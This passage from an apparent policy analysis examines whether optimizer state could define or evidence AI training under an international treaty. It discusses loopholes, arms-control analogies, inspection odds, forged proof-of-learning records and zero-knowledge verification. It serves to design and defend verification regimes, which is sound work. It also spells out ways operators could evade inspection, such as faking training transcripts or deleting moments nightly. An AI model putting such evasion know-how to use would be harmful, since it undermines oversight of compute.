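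Drafters might also be tempted to exempt gradient buffers by name, to make clear that temporary data don't count. That would open a large loophole. Suppose the program multiplies the buffer by 0.9 after each update instead of setting it to zero. The next backward pass adds the new gradient on top, so the buffer now contains

$$u_t = 0.9\, u_{t-1} + g_t$$

This is exactly the momentum that SGD with momentum stores, and Muon can compute its update from the same array. The operator has changed one line of code, and the state is in a buffer that the treaty exempts.

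If "individual weights" in the per-weight draft meant that every weight in the network must have a statistic, an operator could escape the test by training one layer with plain SGD. LoRA would escape too, because its frozen weights have no moments. That is welcome for small tuning jobs, but an operator could also exempt a large run by freezing a few weights.

### How much state, for how long?

A threshold of 100 GB of optimizer state would exempt the LoRA job and the weather model but still catch the large Adam run. LoRA at rank 16 would train about 175 million weights in the 70-billion-parameter model, with 1.4 GB of 32-bit moments. The weather model would have 0.4 GB, and the large Adam run would have 560 GB.

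It would also exempt any large training run that used an optimizer that needs little memory. SCALE, the optimizer that keeps one moment for the output layer, would store about a billion numbers for the same model, or 4 GB. LoRA tuning at rank 64 would store 1.4 billion, so any limit on stored values that prohibited the SCALE run would also prohibit the LoRA job.

Even among runs with the same optimizer, a model with a larger optimizer state can have used less training compute, because training on more text raises the compute but not the size of the state. The Commission lists the training compute of several unnamed models to justify the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. One language model had 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another had 600 million parameters but was trained on far more text, and took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If both used Adam with 32-bit moments, the model below the threshold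 would have had 30 GB of moments and the one above it 5 GB.

A minimum duration would not help much. Exempting state that exists for less than a day would protect short experiments, but an operator could delete the moments every night and let them rebuild. At 100 wasted steps per deletion, this would add about 10% to the computation in the earlier 100-day example. Drafters could instead apply the minimum to the total time an operator holds any state, but inspectors would then need a record of every chip's activity, which they could use to estimate the FLOP directly.

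The word "holds" would also cover an archived checkpoint that nobody has opened for years. Replacing it with "holds and changes" would exempt archives, but it would also exempt a run that the operator paused before an inspection. Drafters could instead require operators to declare old checkpoints by a fixed date. The declaration would have to identify each file, since an operator could otherwise pass off a new checkpoint as an old one.

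### Who holds it?

A per-chip threshold would miss a sharded training run, since the moments of the 70-billion-parameter model take up only about 0.55 GB on each of 1,024 chips. The drafts therefore count all the state an operator holds, but this causes trouble for companies that tune models for others. A service running 400 customers' LoRA jobs at once, at 1.4 GB each, would hold as much state as the large Adam run. Counting each model separately would exempt the service, but inspectors would then have to prove that 1,024 fragments belonged to one model.

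The word "holds" also has to cover optimizer state on rented and borrowed machines, since a developer could keep the moments in a cloud company's data centre and the weights in its own. The Commission faces a similar problem when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service, and its guidelines treat control over the model's weights as an important factor in deciding who modified it. A treaty could likewise attribute optimizer state to whoever controls the weights it helps change. If a government hid training behind a nominally private company, control would be harder to prove than possession.

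### When the test becomes a ban on changing weights

The any-data draft would be unusable without exceptions. Drafters would probably exempt step counters, learning rates and training text, because these exist in every training run or on machines that aren't training. But with those exceptions, the test would again miss plain SGD. An operator could also hide optimizer state among the exempt items, for example by calling a set of row and column sums a table of learning rates. That label would be fairly accurate for Adafactor, which uses the sums to set the size of each weight's step.

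The drafters could avoid this argument by removing the reference to stored data from the clause and prohibiting any change to the weights that uses gradients. That version covers SGD, Muon and Adafactor, and it resembles the Commission's phrase about parameter updates, but it leaves optimizer state out of the definition.

If Scher and colleagues also dropped gradients from the clause, the ban would cover every change to a model's weights, including compressing them from 16 to 8 bits to serve the model more cheaply, or averaging two finished models. They want to preserve the use of existing AI, and banning these operations would make that use more expensive without stopping any training.

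Neither version would resolve the Titans case, because the served model changes weights using gradients. Size would not settle it either. Suppose the memory has 10 million weights and a server keeps a separate copy for each of 1,000 conversations. The server then holds 10 billion momentum values, ten times as many as the prohibited SCALE run would store. But each memory serves one conversation, while a training run changes weights that every later user will share. A drafter could exempt changes that the operator discards when a conversation ends, but this would not cover a memory that lasts for months, which users may want.

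The existing laws have a similar gap. Read literally, the Commission's phrase about parameter updates could include the computation that updates a Titans memory. The AI Act's explanatory text limits the cumulative total to work before deployment, but the narrower definition for smaller models does not repeat that limit. Scher and Thiergart expect that international rules may eventually have to cover inference and post-training, so some drafters may prefer a rule that covers models like Titans.

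### Bombers, tankers and visible differences

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union used the same kinds of large aircraft for different jobs. A Soviet tanker, for example, could have the same airframe as a heavy bomber. The 1979 SALT II treaty limited bombers but not tankers. Each side relied mainly on satellites to check the other, so negotiators needed a difference that was visible in satellite images.

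They agreed that an aircraft of a bomber type would not count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences", such as a missing bomb bay, showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 of its tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, although both countries said for several years that they would respect its limits.

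A visible difference need not be functional. The United States added rounded fairings to the wing roots of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The fairings did not help the aircraft carry missiles, and they were a reliable marker only while the United States chose to put them on the right aircraft.

Optimizer state falls between the bomb bay and the fairing, because Adam's moments help a model learn but training can be done without them. SALT II also worked in the opposite direction, exempting an aircraft when a visible feature showed that it could not be a bomber. The absence of optimizer state does not show that a server cannot train, since the server can use plain SGD or create the moments when it needs them.

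Creating optimizer state takes almost no time, because the program only has to fill two arrays with zeros. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a server with eight H200 chips could write the 560 GB in about 15 milliseconds at the chips' rated memory speed. Refitting a tanker as a bomber takes far longer, and the work might be visible. A satellite cannot see into a chip's memory, so optimizer state fails the requirement that the other side can observe the difference by its own means.

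A limit on network connections would come much closer to the SALT II standard. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate freely within groups of, for example, 128, while limiting each group's outside connection to little more than what the text of users' requests and answers needs. If 1,000 users each received 50 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token, the answers would need only 0.2 MB per second. Sending one set of 16-bit gradients for the 70-billion-parameter model over a 1 MB-per-second link would take almost 39 hours. The chips physically could not join other groups in ordinary large-scale training, whichever optimizer they used. Training methods that communicate less often would weaken this limit, and Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

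### Lists of chemicals and a general purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead counts any toxic chemical, and anything used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion. The convention also has three lists, called schedules, of specific chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. The first contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin. The third includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which industry now uses to make plastics.

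The lists guide inspectors, but the prohibition also covers chemicals that are not on them. Chlorine is unlisted because industry uses so much of it, yet using it as a weapon is illegal. The Soviet Union's Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the general-purpose criterion already prohibited them as weapons. Member countries added them to the first schedule in 2019, and the change took effect in 2020.

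A training treaty could copy this structure. It would define regulated training as any process that changes a network's weights to alter what the network can do, unless the training is for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. Operators would also have to declare the types of data named on a separate list, such as Adam's moments, Muon's average and Adafactor's sums. The prohibition would cover training with a new optimizer from the start, even if adding the optimizer's data to the list took two years.

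In theory, this structure gives the right answer in all seven cases. The SGD run is illegal even though it leaves nothing that is on the list. The LoRA job and the weather model are permitted in purpose and amount. The archived checkpoint is not a process, and the treaty could name memory updates in served models as a permitted purpose. The general definition determines all of these answers, so the drafters could delete the list without changing them. The list is useful only for showing inspectors where to look.

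The comparison with chemical weapons is also limited. Sarin has almost no legitimate use, but forbidden and permitted training use the same optimizers. The moments are more like phosgene, which many factories hold legitimately. An inspector can compare a factory's phosgene with its output of plastics, but can tell little from the size of the moments about how much training an operator has done. Inspectors would need something like FLOP to measure that. They would also need evidence of purpose, since a model tuned to write better computer code may be equally useful to an office and an attacker.

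The general-purpose criterion would therefore cover the cases the test misses, but it would not remove the false positives. Inspectors would still find listed data on many permitted machines and have to ask the operator what it was for.

### The best case for the test

The strongest argument for an optimizer-state test is that it replaces difficult judgements with a fact about a machine. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer may contest this, and the Commission then has to weigh test results and other evidence against a standard that rises as models improve. Under an optimizer-state test, inspectors would instead check whether the machine holds a second moment for each weight, which developers should agree on even if they disagree about the model's abilities.

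Developers can also tell in advance whether the test covers them, because they choose the optimizer before training starts, and the size of its state follows from the number of parameters and the number format. Compute is harder to predict. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold.

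A training run also takes time to reach a FLOP limit. The large runs in the table would pass 10²⁴ FLOP only after almost 80% of their training, whereas Adam's moments take up their full memory after the first step. An inspector who found them at a site where nobody may train could act without first proving how much training had taken place.

An optimizer-state test also does not depend on a number that becomes outdated as chips get faster. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that dozens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. An optimizer-state test would need revision too, but because of changes in developers' methods rather than their budgets.

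California's law provides useful criteria for judging such definitions. Each year, a state agency must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The per-weight draft does well on the first criterion, fairly well on the second, and badly on the third because outsiders do not yet have a trusted way to search the memory.

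The draft would work best at a site that declares only inference, under an agreement that bans all training there. It would then be right to catch the LoRA job and the weather model, since both would be violations. Operators could move archived checkpoints elsewhere before the rule took effect and declare any Titans model in advance. Of the seven cases, the draft would still misclassify only the SGD run, although the Adafactor run could avoid detection with a small change.

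Baker and colleagues warn that verifying a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose. Because the test ignores capability, it treats a student's experiment at the site the same as an attempt to train a frontier model. The exemption for Titans also gives an operator a way to hide a secret training run, since momentum from that run would look much like momentum from a served model's memory. Inspectors would have to establish which weights each array belonged to and whether the operator discarded those weights after each conversation.

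## What can optimizer state prove if it is not the deciding test?

A treaty could define training some other way and still use optimizer state as evidence. Finding it would give inspectors a reason to ask questions, although they will often find none if the operator expected a search. Optimizer state is more useful in the records of a declared training run, because an honest operator needs it to pass a check. It can also support other signs of training, but some of those signs fail in the same circumstances as optimizer state does.

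### A reason to ask questions

An agreement could let inspectors look more closely when they find optimizer state. It could also create a rebuttable presumption, which treats the machine as used for training unless the operator shows otherwise. Either way, the operator would have to explain what the machine was doing.

How much the discovery should change the inspectors' opinion depends on how often hidden training and permitted work each show state:

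$$\text{odds after finding state} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of hidden training with state}}{\text{share of permitted work with state}}$$

In an invented example, inspectors check 2,000 machines, of which 20 are secretly training a model. Optimizer state is present on 5% of the permitted machines. At first it is present on 90% of the machines with hidden training, but this falls to 20% once operators adapt.

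| | Before operators adapt | After operators adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with state | 18 hidden, 99 permitted | 4 hidden, 99 permitted |
| Chance that such a machine is secretly training | 15% | 4% |
| Machines without state | 2 hidden, 1,881 permitted | 16 hidden, 1,881 permitted |
| Chance that such a machine is secretly training | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Finding state multiplies the odds by | 18 | 4 |
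| Not finding state divides the odds by | 9.5 | 1.2 |

Before the search, each machine had a 1% chance of secretly training. After operators adapt, a machine without state still has a 0.8% chance, so a clean result provides little reassurance. Finding state still quadruples the odds that a machine is secretly training, so it can be informative even though inspectors would now find only 4 of the 20 machines doing so.

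Finding optimizer state is most informative where permitted work rarely involves it. If only 0.5% of permitted machines had it, as might be true at a site that declares only inference, finding it would multiply the odds of hidden training by 40, even after operators adapted. A treaty could lower that rate by requiring operators to list the machines on which they fine-tune models. But if adaptation made state rarer in hidden training than in permitted work, finding it would be slight evidence against hidden training.

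On these figures, optimizer state works better as a trigger than as a presumption. Even before operators adapt, 99 of the 117 machines with state are doing permitted work, so a presumption would initially be wrong for about 85% of them. That may be acceptable if honest operators can easily rebut it. A company fine-tuning a permitted model could identify the weights that the state belongs to and let the verifier repeat a few training steps. A company with poor records might be unable to do this even if it had broken no rule.

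The agreement also has to cover operators who refuse to answer. Shavit compares this with a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate would suggest guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation has a similar presumption, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The same rule would need to cover an operator who deletes the state after inspectors ask about it.

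Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding first request clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. The verifier could then inspect the suspicious site more often, ask the operator to let more people see its code, and in extreme cases demand that the operator switch off its chips. Optimizer state alone would rarely justify more than a request for clarification.

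### Re-running a declared run

A verifier can use saved state to check an operator's declaration of a training run. Shavit calls the record of a run a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in the order the program used it, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. As in Cankaya's audit design, the operator first hands over only hashes and later loads the originals into an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

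There, the verifier's program checks the originals against the hashes, picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. It accepts a segment if

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \delta$$

Here $W_{i+k}$ are the recorded weights at the end of the segment, $W'_{i+k}$ are the weights from the re-run, and $\delta$ is a tolerance for small differences between chips. The random weight snapshots that Shavit wants chips to save connect the transcript to real machines. He calculates that if each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, inspectors would need to check about 770 of an operator's 100,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

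Shavit adds in a footnote that the checkpoints of an Adam run should include the optimizer state. Without it, the verifier can't repeat the next step exactly. In the earlier one-weight example, repeating the second step without the moments moved the weight in the opposite direction. Running more steps wouldn't fix the error, because the program would compute every later gradient from slightly wrong weights.

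Each way of working around missing state has a drawback. The verifier could start from the first step, when both moments are zero, but would then have to repeat the whole run up to the disputed segment. The operator could reset the moments at every checkpoint and record the resets, but resetting might slow learning. For SGD with momentum, the verifier could recover the running average from two consecutive copies of the weights by dividing the change by the learning rate. For Adam, the same calculation gives only the ratio of the two moments.

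An honest operator who uses Adam therefore has a reason to keep the state, whereas a ban would encourage operators to delete it. An operator who trains with plain SGD can pass the check with weights alone, so missing moments are suspicious only if the operator claims to have used an optimizer that keeps them. Even a perfect record shows only that the declared run took place, and the operator may still have trained another model on other chips.

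### Forged records

Shavit's check builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. The owner logs the weights at intervals, the examples in each batch, a signature of the data, and the training settings. The verifier tests whether the initial weights look random, then re-runs the training that produced the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Genuine changes tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues expected forged ones to be among the largest. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

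All seven later helped show that this was wrong. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, begin with an attack that another group had proposed. A thief draws a straight line from some initial weights to the stolen ones, records closely spaced points along it as checkpoints, and alters the training data so that the gradients are almost zero. When the verifier re-runs a segment, the weights barely move, but the next false checkpoint is close enough to fall within the tolerance.

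Fang and colleagues found that this attack worked only when the verifier was lenient, for example by allowing a 10% difference after 100 steps. It failed on one image dataset when they allowed only a 1% difference after 10 steps. Their own attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. They also showed that a forger can control which updates the verifier checks, because it checks only the largest ones. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

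Adding Adam's moments to the record gives a forger another thing to fake. A forger could claim enormous second moments, which would make Adam's steps so small that a re-run would barely move the weights, whatever the data. Closely spaced false checkpoints would then pass. The verifier should therefore compare the moments as well as the weights at the end of each segment, and look for sudden jumps between checkpoints. Baker and colleagues list replicable optimizer states among their checks against forgery.

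Many of the other repairs on their list come from a 2023 paper by Choi and colleagues. If the operator must use verifiably random initial weights and data order, attacks that depend on carefully arranged data no longer work. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was most recently trained on.

Tests that take little compute are necessary on every checkpoint because re-running a sample of training segments can miss a forgery. Suppose an operator joins the records of two different runs, so that one of 1,000 segments is false. A verifier who re-runs 20 random segments has a 2% chance of picking the false one. If a tenth of the segments were false, the chance of picking at least one would be 88%.

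An operator could also submit code that copies finished weights out of the training data instead of learning them. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring separate code for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update rule. The update rule would be allowed to use only current and past gradients, which still permits Adam. The verifier could then replace the operator's backward pass with its own and check whether the results agree.

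Researchers have done only limited experiments on these repairs. Randomising the data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own examples during training. And evidence used to verify a treaty has to withstand a stronger opponent than evidence in an ownership dispute. Shavit points out that the operator knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on forging another than the original run cost. But the operator has to commit to a record before knowing which tests the verifier will use.

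### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, an operator could prove this way that a training run followed the rules while keeping the weights and moments secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every update step from audits of a particular property of training. Some of these audits take the same amount of work however many steps the run took.

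Proving every training step is slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to the length of training runs and the state they carry from step to step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image-recognition network. At that pace, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

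Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving only how well the finished model performs. The operator commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the operator proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so the auditor learns nothing about how the operator trained the model, and a model trained in violation of a treaty could pass.

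In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose checking random steps from a whole training run. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of the model's design, data and initial weights. During the run, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and devices on the network record traffic between servers. When the auditor picks a step, the operator re-runs it and proves that the results match the hashes.

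The re-run has to match the original exactly, but ordinary GPU training can give different results each time because the order in which the chips add numbers can vary. Keeping the order fixed added 1.6–8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of about 2–10% for a 405-billion-parameter model. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at roughly 500,000 times the training itself.

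Optimizer state would greatly reduce the storage needed to let the auditor choose any step from the whole run. In this design, the operator keeps the weights from each of the last 100 steps, which takes 81 TB. To cover the whole run, the operator must either keep every set of weights or save checkpoints with optimizer state and replay the steps between them. For a run of 100,000 steps, keeping all the weights would take 81,000 TB. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, at 12 bytes per weight, would take less than 500 TB.

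Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, so it would miss much of current frontier training.

### Optimizer state beside other markers

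A verifier who has no record of a run could combine optimizer state with other signs of training.

| Marker | What the verifier observes | Training that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Numbers that the optimizer keeps between updates | Plain SGD and sign descent |
| Backward passes | Chips computing gradients | Methods that use only forward passes |
| Lasting weight change | Weights that differ between two inspections | LoRA, if the verifier checks only the original weights |
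| Total computation | The number of operations over a period | Small runs fall below any threshold |

Methods that use only forward passes make small random changes to the weights and use the resulting losses to decide how to adjust them. They are usually very inefficient for training large models. A test based on weight change would be too broad, because compressing a model for serving also changes its weights.

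Total computation is the only one of the four that measures the size of a run, but inference uses computation too. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the chip-hours a site used with those its declared work should have needed. This comparison is difficult because chips can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their rated speed.

Suppose a site uses 24,000 chip-hours, and the verifier assumes the declared work ran at 50% of the rated speed. If the operator achieved 60%, that work needed only 20,000 chip-hours, and the other 4,000 were free for hidden training. If the verifier assumed 60% and an honest operator achieved only 50%, the verifier would find 4,000 chip-hours that the operator could not explain.

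### Markers that fail together

A second marker adds less evidence if the same permitted work produces both. Suppose again that hidden training shows each marker 90% of the time and permitted work shows it 5% of the time. If two markers were unrelated, finding both would multiply the odds of hidden training by 18 × 18 = 324. But a company that fine-tunes all of a model's weights with AdamW has optimizer state, runs backward passes and changes the weights. If the same 5% of permitted machines show all three markers, finding all three multiplies the odds by no more than 18. Measuring total computation would add more evidence because it helps distinguish a small tuning job from a large training run.

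A test for optimizer state could miss a violation if the operator switched to plain SGD, but that switch leaves the backward passes, the weight change and nearly all the computation. A method that uses only forward passes and keeps no running averages would also eliminate the backward passes, but the weights would still change and the run would probably need far more computation.

Markers also fail together when they depend on the same device. Searching for moments and checking for weight changes both require a trusted way to read memory, so an operator who defeats that mechanism defeats both checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure processor that could also verify limits on total training computation, but a flaw in the processor could disable all three checks. Combining a memory search with a separate power sensor avoids this weakness.

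None of the four markers helps with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, because inspectors cannot take measurements there. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards and using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. An operator cannot defeat any of these methods by changing the optimizer.
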